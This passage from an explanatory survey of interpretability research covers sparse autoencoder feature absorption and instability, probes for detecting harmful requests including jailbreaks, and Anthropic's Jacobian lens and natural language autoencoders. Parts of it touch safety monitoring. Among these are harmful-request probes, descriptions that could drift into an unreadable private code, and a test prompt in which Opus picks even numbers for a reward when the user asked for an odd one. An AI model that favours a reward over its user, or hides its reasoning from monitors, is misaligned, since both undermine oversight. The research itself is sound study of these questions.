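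On this view, if nothing lies between the rays, the seven days could be seven ordinary features that happen to form a ring. Olah suggested that a model with a continuous circle might place "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something like this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

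Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved a day about as much as clock times did. The researchers then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed its representation of the weekday halfway towards a neighbouring day, which changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. A push of the same size along a direction that separates early from late, and lies outside the circle, changed the predicted time by one to two hours. Llama therefore represents the time of day outside the circle rather than in the gaps between the days.

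When a sentence left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," the activations moved along the line from one day to the centre of the circle, rather than around the circle towards the other day.

*Spokes, not a Ring* conflicts with *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), which reports that distances along such curves match differences in the model's output. Gupta and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the layer where the activation is changed. When they moved the activation steadily round the circle near the end of the model, the output changed smoothly. When they did the same at layer 2, with most of the model still to process the result, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly between days. The layer 2 result is better evidence about the circle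 itself, because an intervention near the output partly tests how the model turns vectors into scores for words.

Weekdays may be a poor test of continuity, because there are only seven of them and people seldom write about anything in between. Gupta and colleagues leave concepts that vary smoothly, such as colour, for later work.

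## First-letter features: when a plausible description is wrong

Even when a concept lies along a single direction, a sparse autoencoder's feature for it can fail to fire on some examples. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with the first letters of words. First letters make a clear test because there is no dispute that "short" starts with S, whereas people can disagree about whether a feature for inner conflict should have fired on a passage.

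### The spelling task

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word such as "dog", and the model had to supply the D. Every test word was a single token. The input doesn't include the letters inside a token, so the model must have learned the spelling during training. The researchers saved the residual stream at the new word.

For each letter, they trained a linear probe on these activations, using 80 per cent of the words for training and the rest for testing. A linear probe is a classifier that takes the dot product of the activation with one learned direction and outputs yes if the result is above a threshold. Unlike an autoencoder, it learns from labelled examples, so someone has to decide in advance what to look for.

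The researchers then searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the feature closest to each probe. One or two features clearly stood out for each letter, but in no dictionary did they classify words as well as the probes did. In dictionaries with few active features per token, the first-letter features were specific but missed many words that start with their letter. In those with many active features, they caught more of these words but also fired on words that start with other letters.

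Some misses are harmless. In one dictionary, the letter L has one feature for lowercase "l" and another for capital "L". This is ordinary feature splitting, and the two features are easy to recognise and combine.

### The feature that skips "short"

Feature 6510, from a layer 3 dictionary, looks like a feature for words that start with S. It fires on most such words, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and Gemma can spell it. Feature 1085 fires instead, on "short", "SHORT" and other variants, so anyone reading its panel would take it for a feature about that one word.

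Feature 1085 also encodes the initial S. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly as feature 6510, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction. When the researchers switched it off, the score of the correct letter fell far more than when they switched off any other feature. When they removed the part of its direction that lies along the probe and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared.

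Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has taken over part of the general one's role. They found it in every language model dictionary they tested, including some they trained themselves on small Qwen and Llama models. The missing London boroughs showed that a dictionary can lack a feature for something the model has learned. Here the feature exists and has a sensible description, but a panel shows only text on which the feature fires, so readers can't see where it should fire but doesn't.

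### Why training rewards the gap

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for everything else about the word "short". Suppose both have length one and are perpendicular. The activation is s on an ordinary S-word and s + h on "short". A dictionary with two features can rebuild these activations in two ways:

| | Activations on an ordinary S-word | Cost | Activations on "short" | Cost |
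|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features, s and h | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorption, s and the combined direction | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of the activations. The combined direction, scaled to length one, needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, just as the combined feature for "the" in physics did in the one-layer model. Both dictionaries rebuild every word perfectly, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower with absorption.

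The encoder can easily keep the S feature from activating on "short". If it takes the dot product with s − h instead of s, an ordinary S-word gives (s − h) · s = 1, and "short" gives (s − h) · (s + h) = 1 − 1 = 0.

In their own proof, Chanin and colleagues leave the combined direction at its full length, so their cost falls from 2 to 1. They also show that partial absorption already helps. Suppose the second feature points along h + δs, with δ between 0 and 1. The S feature then only needs an activation of 1 − δ on "short". If we count lengths, the total cost is

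(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 at δ = ½ and 1.41 at δ = 1. It keeps falling as δ rises to 1, so training in small steps should not stall partway.

The general feature remains and looks intact because "short" is only one of many words that start with S. Full absorption is also consistent with Dorrell's proof that an ideal dictionary never contains a feature that fires only when another feature is already active.

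Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature appeared only alongside a general one, absorption occurred. In another version, the strength of the general feature varied slightly. The autoencoder's general feature then fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when the specific one was present, and did not fire when the true strength dropped to 0.75. A weak activation on a feature's panel may therefore mean that the concept is fully present but another feature represents most of it.

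### Measuring the gaps

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues look for words that the probe gets right but on which none of the letter's main features fires. They count a case as absorption if one other feature has by far the largest effect on the spelling when switched off and points slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. It was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token.

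The measure misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature still fires weakly, so the true rate is probably higher. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so changes at the word itself have little effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, skips the switching-off step and instead measures how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction. This works in any layer but gives less direct evidence that the model uses the contribution.

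Spelling is an unusual concept, and most features have no probe to compare them with. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Tian, Tian and Hu therefore measured sensitivity without labels or descriptions. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked for ten new, similar ones. For a watermelon feature, a new passage might mention a watermelon-eating contest. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires.

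In a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had descriptions that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6 per cent) fired on no more than half of the new passages a language model wrote, and 23 (2 per cent) on no more than a fifth. A good description therefore usually goes with decent sensitivity but doesn't guarantee it. The model's writing did not cause these failures. Human raters who didn't know which passages were which judged 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of further real examples.

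Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. These averages cover only features that fire fairly often and still fire on short extracts. These criteria excluded 79 per cent of the features in the largest dictionaries. Ten passages are also too few to reveal small gaps reliably, because a feature that misses one case in twenty will still fire on all ten about 60 per cent of the time.

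### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

If the sparsity penalty causes absorption, a different training rule might prevent it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions.

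Suppose the S feature is among the first 2,048 and the "short" feature comes later. On "short", the smallest dictionary must reconstruct s + h without the "short" feature. If the S feature fires, only h is missing and the squared error is 1. If it does not fire, the squared error is 2. Absorption still saves the full dictionary an activation, but it now increases the smallest dictionary's error.

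Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with an otherwise similar autoencoder, both with an average of 40 active features per token:

| | Ordinary | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed for each letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50 per cent longer, and the features' descriptions scored about as well as before. Removing nine tenths of the absorption is well worth the extra training time.

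The researchers also followed one feature through several dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, the feature fires on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 features, "Lily" and "Sue" have features of their own, and the general feature doesn't fire on either name. Someone who looked only at this dictionary might conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features also has a separate feature for each name, but its general feature still fires on both.

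The protection works only if the general feature is in an earlier group than the specific one. If both are in the same group, every reconstruction includes both or neither, and training still favours absorption. *HiPACE* (2026) points out that the loss alone doesn't ensure that the general feature comes first. That requires a further assumption about the data or the training. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity also declines in larger Matryoshka dictionaries, so the kind of absorption this design prevents can't be the only cause of gaps.

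More recent designs arrange the features in a tree, as in *Tree SAE* (2026), or replace single directions with small subspaces. Researchers still test both mainly on first letters, though *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. A design that does well on first letters could still leave gaps in features for deception or bias, where gaps would matter more.

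Features that show less absorption can still be the wrong ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a test with artificial activations, built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. These directions were the true features. About 20 were active at a time, and some were much more common than others, as in real text. The Matryoshka design and two others explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fixed-number rule that OpenAI used for GPT-4 recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the features recovered were common ones.

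This test is hard because random directions in 100 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.1, so the 19 other active features add an error of roughly √19 × 0.1, or 0.44, to each reading. But when all the features were equally common, the fixed-number rule recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so crowding alone doesn't explain the failures.

### The same data, a different start

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check a dictionary against, but researchers can train a second dictionary and see whether it finds the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two dictionaries of 32,768 features each, trained on the same MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

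The researchers used an algorithm to pair the features of the two dictionaries one to one, making the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, 30 per cent were.

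The share of features found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine for the same Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these are rare or hard to describe, but some have good descriptions. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on detection. The feature matched to it in the second dictionary responds to fragments inside longer words, often in other languages, and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.10. Someone who trained only the second dictionary might never learn that Pythia has a direction for those citations.

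The share of features that dictionaries have in common depends on the method. Earlier studies had found that over 90 per cent of features in GPT-2 dictionaries were shared, but those dictionaries were smaller and used the older penalty on activations. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that dictionaries trained with this penalty overlap more. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Absorption is probably not the main cause of the differences between dictionaries, because allowing more features to be active reduces absorption but also reduced the overlap.

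The 0.7 threshold is strict. If you compared a feature with 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions, the closest would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15. Two features with a similarity of 0.5 are therefore far more alike than chance would explain, but they still count as unshared.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such partial matches. Suppose one dictionary covers a plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, like the primary colours in the earlier example, and a second covers the same plane with those directions turned by 60 degrees. Each feature then has a cosine of 0.5 with its nearest counterpart, so none counts as shared, although both dictionaries have found the same plane. The researchers showed in artificial data that autoencoders can recover such a subspace reliably while dividing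 it differently each time.

They also estimated how likely each feature from several real models was to reappear in a new training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare details of wording. This makes the 30 per cent figure less alarming, since the features that two runs share are the most important ones. It also suggests checking that a feature reappears in a second dictionary before building an argument on it.

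### Features from a model that has learned nothing

A feature could reappear in every dictionary and still come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues raised this possibility when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and still got features that were easy to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested it on much larger models, up to Pythia 6.9B, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

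They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. In some versions they kept the trained input vectors for tokens, and in others they randomised these too. They also used Pythia before its first training step. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that even repeats of the same token had different vectors.

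A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the random versions were close to those for the trained model, while the control scored little better than guessing. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

A random transformer can produce describable features because it still gives each word a consistent vector. Text is already sparse, in that any particular word is absent from most positions. If an activation is a sum of a few features, multiplying it by any matrix W keeps that form:

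W(f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …) = f₁(Ww₁) + f₂(Ww₂) + …

The directions change, but the strengths f₁ and f₂ stay the same, so we can still use an autoencoder to look for them. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that these steps preserve or even increase sparsity, but they did not determine which effect explains the result for transformers.

The features of trained and random models differ, even when their descriptions get similar average scores. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models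 it stayed low, because most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

Heap and colleagues show that a high average description score is not evidence that autoencoders have found what a trained model has learned. They say explicitly that their result doesn't show that autoencoders fail to find it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to several languages and to photographs, is very different from the single-word features of a random model. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess-playing models, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. An important concept in chess need not be rare or tied to one symbol, so less of the structure comes directly from the input.

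The result also doesn't undermine experiments in which changing a feature changes the output in a way that fits its description, because a random model's output has no meaning to change. But an effect on the output shows only that the model responds to a direction, not that training the autoencoder was necessary to find it or that the model treats it as a unit. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 on a test of editing facts in a trained model, against 0.72 for ordinary ones.

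### What the reconstruction loses

Every dictionary also leaves part of the activation out, so the model predicts text less well when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. The scores of 79 per cent for the one-layer model and 98.2 per cent for GPT-4 come from this formula:

share recovered = (L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L)

where L is the model's normal prediction loss, L̂ is the loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activations.

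This number is misleadingly high because it compares the reconstruction with zeros, which raise the loss far more. Suppose the normal loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12, and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.18. The share recovered is 98.2 per cent, but the 0.18 increase in loss means the model typically gives the correct next token about a sixth less probability. These losses are invented, but they show how the GPT-4 dictionary of Gao and colleagues could score so high and still make GPT-4 noticeably worse at predicting text.

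The Matryoshka dictionaries explain slightly less of the variance than ordinary ones, but when many features are active per token, Gemma predicts text about equally well from either reconstruction. Some of what a dictionary leaves out must therefore affect Gemma's predictions more than the rest.

### Probes for harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the missing part can include information people want. They tested whether autoencoder features could help detect users who ask a chat model for something harmful. They trained classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B and tested them on new kinds of requests, including some with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety training. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

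The researchers expected features to do well here. A probe that uses the whole activation can latch on to accidental patterns in its training examples, while a classifier with only a few meaningful features has less opportunity to do so. The results went the other way:

- A linear probe on the full activation was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of requests.
- The best single feature could not even separate the training examples.
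- About 20 features together fitted the training examples and similar new ones, but did clearly worse on the new kinds of requests.
- Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.
- A linear probe on the reconstruction also did worse than one on the real activation, so the autoencoder had discarded something relevant.

Smith and colleagues note that harmful intent may not be a single concept in Gemma. The probe could be combining many weak signals, in which case the autoencoder might be working as intended. Either way, the probe performed better and needed less compute, and this result was one reason the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

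Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a broader study of probing. They recall in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that features repeatedly looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared each time they found a strong, simple method to compare them with.

These comparisons favour probes in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Features are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues used them to find that their harmful and harmless training examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, and corrected this before training the final probes. Without that correction, the probes might have learned to detect brackets. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could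 also uncover such accidental patterns.

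## Claude: activations read out as words and sentences

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features, but someone still has to work out what each feature means. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that describe the whole activation in words instead. The Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of tokens, and a natural language autoencoder writes a few short paragraphs. These descriptions are easier to read than a panel of highlighted text, but they can mislead in new ways.

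### The logit lens

The Jacobian lens builds on an older, simpler method called the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the activation after an earlier layer instead of the last one. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of that activation.

This works fairly well near the end of the model, where the few remaining layers change the residual stream only a little. In early layers the top tokens are often meaningless, perhaps because the model stores a concept there along a different direction from the one the unembedding reads.

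Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the unembedding takes the score for "cat" from the first and the score for "dog" from the second. After some middle layer the activation is (0.2, 1), so the logit lens gives "dog". But if the later layers turn any vector (a, b) into (a + 2b, 0.5b), the final vector is (2.2, 0.5), and the model writes "cat". We need to know what the later layers will do to the middle layer's activation to read that activation correctly.

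### Averaging the effect of a small change

In a real model that effect depends on the rest of the text, so no single formula describes it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, a team at Anthropic approximates it with an average:

1. They run the model on a prompt and choose a layer ℓ and a token position t.
2. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream at that point would change each number in the final residual stream, at the same position or a later one, t′. These rates of change form a square matrix, the Jacobian.
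3. They average the Jacobians over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text.

This gives one matrix for each layer:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

To read an activation h from that layer, they multiply it by J and then do what the model does at the end:

scores = W × norm(Jh)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W is the unembedding matrix. Sorting the words by score gives the list. If J left every vector unchanged, this would be the same as the logit lens. In the two-dimensional example, J has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 0.5), and applying it correctly gives "cat".

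The method averages Jacobians over many prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to express a concept in words and what it is doing with the concept in that particular text. Averaging keeps mainly the general tendency.

The lens also works better when it covers later positions as well as the next token. In Anthropic's tests, versions that covered only the next token did just slightly better than the logit lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's request, explains why later positions matter with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves facts about Jordan, including basketball, as soon as it reads his name. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after his name, but it may well come up later.

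The tuned lens also uses one matrix per layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. It tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. The reviewer's explanation is that such training picks up everything that usually accompanies a concept, including conclusions the model has not yet computed. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger the processing that produces those conclusions.

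### Counting to five

Anthropic's interactive display applies the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a short prompt to count to five and "introspect deeply". The central grid has one cell for each pair of token position and layer, and each cell shows the top-ranked token. Users can pin a word to see its rank in every cell as a heatmap. They can also select a position to read the full list at each layer, or select a layer and read along the text.

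Sonnet's reply counts to five. The grid contains words for counting, and also "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also rank near the top until the last few layers, where the list switches to the next token. These words show that Sonnet's activations carry information about the second half of the instruction, which is not reflected in the reply. They are unsurprising, since the prompt asked for introspection, and they are not evidence that Sonnet is conscious.

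### Spiders, sums and citrus fruit

The lens is more informative when it shows a step the model needs but never writes. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet has to identify the animal, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Neuronpedia uses a similar question to introduce its public version of the display, which runs on Qwen.

The researchers then tested whether Sonnet uses this step. The lens assigns every token its own direction in each layer. They measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts without changing the rest of the activation. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such a swap produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

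Swapping the answers works only in later layers than swapping the animals, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to get the answer. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction contains a little of "8" and that swapping the animal changes the answer directly. The reviewer found this convincing overall, though in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

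In arithmetic, the steps appear in order. Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49 to "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the end of the prompt, 21 reaches the top of the list about 71 per cent of the way through the model, 42 follows roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 follows only in the final layers. The display covers 25 evenly spaced layers, so the steps may overlap more than they appear to. But a separate method, based on average differences between activations, places them at the same depths.

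The lens can also pick up a concept unrelated to the text. The researchers told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top token across a range of layers was "orange". In the last layers it was "edly", the rest of the word.

When the model was told to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when the model was asked to think about it, but more often than with no instruction. Just mentioning a concept could have almost as much effect as asking the model to think about it. A word may therefore be in the list only because it came up in the prompt.

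### What the lists leave out

The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection", a term for hidden instructions planted in text that a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. The list also doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe eight spiders or a spider with eight legs.

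The readout can include words the model has not read. After the single word "shark", it included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When the researchers gave the model 80 words from one category, nearly all 80 were in the readout after the model had read only the first few. The model was probably representing the category, which the lens could show only as words belonging to it.

Some information affects the output without appearing in the lens at all. The clearest case is the line length that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks along a curve. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of about 46 characters and set it three tasks. They then repeated each task while exchanging every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, along the lens's directions:

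| Task | Numbers in the readout | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line breaks in about the right place | No change |
| Give the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

Sonnet must have information about line length in the first task, or it could not break the lines correctly, but the lens shows that information only when the task requires Sonnet to report the number or reason with it. This pattern held across eleven passages.

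A word can also appear in the lens but play no part in the task. When researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether they asked it to name the language or just to continue the passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Sonnet's answer about the language, and changed its example of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. *J-Space*, an explanatory post on Hugging Face, concludes that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact.

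To estimate how much of an activation the lens covers, the researchers rebuilt activations from as few token directions as possible, much as a sparse autoencoder does with its dictionary. In the middle layers, about 25 directions were typically active, and they explained no more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions would. The researchers call the part of an activation rebuilt from these directions its J-space component.

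This part is small, but it has a large effect on what the model can report. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a J-space component, which held about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. They asked Sonnet to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it, and they tried to replace its choice with another. The replacement was among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time when they used the J-space components, and 5 per cent of the time when they used the remainders, scaled to the same size. A method designed to find directions that lead to words should do well on this test, so the effect on the spider question is stronger evidence, because the model never had to write "spider".

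### A review and two corrections

The reviewer was persuaded that the model has a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful access to it. But the reviewer predicts that the lens will miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and so recommends using it to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour rather than to confirm them. The reviewer takes no firm view on the comparison that the paper's title makes with the "global workspace", which some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious access in the brain.

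The replication on Qwen also found Chinese tokens for "what does this mean" when the model was reading ambiguous sentences. A phrase that takes several tokens in English can be a single Chinese token in Qwen's vocabulary, so what the lens can find depends partly on how the tokeniser divides a language. A separate attempt failed on the much older GPT-2, where the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than this lens did at every layer tested.

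In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the lists are mostly noise. Anthropic's team could not tell whether the lens was failing there or these layers contain nothing that the model could put into words. The R-lens, a variant from other researchers, shows that the lens was at least part of the problem. Calculating a Jacobian means working backwards through every later layer, and errors build up on the way. The R-lens limits these errors by treating some of the quantities that vary in those layers as constants.

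On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 of an open model, while the Jacobian lens first showed it at layer 14. The R-lens's advantage was greatest in the largest model tested and absent in the smallest ones. Most of the concepts that the R-lens shows early eventually appear in the ordinary lens too, so the R-lens is mainly useful for following a calculation from layer to layer.

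In October 2026, Anthropic presented the J++ lens, a further correction. Some token positions have very noisy Jacobians, which distort an average that counts all positions equally. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines these Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The lens also includes the R-lens's change and filters out tokens that appear for no good reason.

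The J++ lens found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens in Anthropic's tests, though Anthropic describes the results as preliminary. It still has one matrix per layer and one direction per token, so it can produce cleaner lists but can't add concepts that have no token of their own.

### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder can describe an activation in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted in place of one token's vector, and generates a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the original activation from the description alone.

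Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers train both copies to reduce the squared reconstruction error, as with a sparse autoencoder. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a good reconstruction.

This goal doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two copies could end up using a code that people can't read, and in early experiments the text became garbled in some runs while the reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer could also repeat the passage the model had been reading, since a copy of the model would then compute nearly the same activation. The 500-token limit prevents it from repeating a long passage in full, though the descriptions sometimes quote from the passage.

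The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages, including what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from activations, so that it would start with readable text, and trained the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. Training the two models together raised that to between 60 and 80 per cent.

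The summaries also influenced the final descriptions, which keep their format of short paragraphs with topic headings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. A description that sounds like an account of a model's reasoning may partly reflect how Opus 4.5 writes such accounts.

### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the description of its activations repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The Jacobian lens gives a similar result for a couplet about a soldier marching into the night: "fight" appears in the lens's output at the start of the second line.

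To test whether the description matched something the model uses, the researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at the line break. When they added it with enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

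Since the edited description contained "mouse", the added vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt offered Opus a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually chose an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting vector, odd numbers became more common, although the edit added no numbers. This is better evidence that the description captured how the model represented the situation. However, Opus's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

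### Checking the descriptions

The researchers also ran five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain. Results improved during training for all three Claude models studied, but sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent, so nearly all of the ability was already present after the training on summaries. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are useful for comparing autoencoders but don't show that an autoencoder is necessary.

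To test whether the descriptions carried information in a private code that depended on exact wording, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions got only a little worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

But the descriptions contain many false statements. The one for the rabbit couplet includes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives as an example of an invented detail. When the model was reading a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text.

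False claims stayed about as common throughout training, even though the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they could use the reconstructor to identify false claims by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Repetition was a more practical guide, because claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers give these claims more weight.

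These checks all compare the description with the text the model was reading. The main reason to use the method is to learn what the model is planning or suspects, but claims about plans or suspicions can't be compared with any text. They could be wrong more or less often than claims about the passage. The researchers therefore look for support from other methods before relying on such claims, including in the safety audits Anthropic carries out before releasing a model.

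### What each method would miss

A list of tokens can't show who did what. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The Jacobian lens could have shown "Russian", but not whether the word referred to the user, the topic or the language of the reply. The descriptions led the researchers to look for training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer hadn't, and they found some.

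Natural language autoencoders can miss information that is important to the model but accounts for little of the activation's variance, because their training rewards whatever helps rebuild the activation. The J-space component accounts for at most about 10 per cent of the variance in the models Anthropic measured, so an autoencoder that explains 70 per cent could in principle leave all of it out. The rabbit in the couplet shows that this doesn't always happen, but a concept's absence from a description is weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

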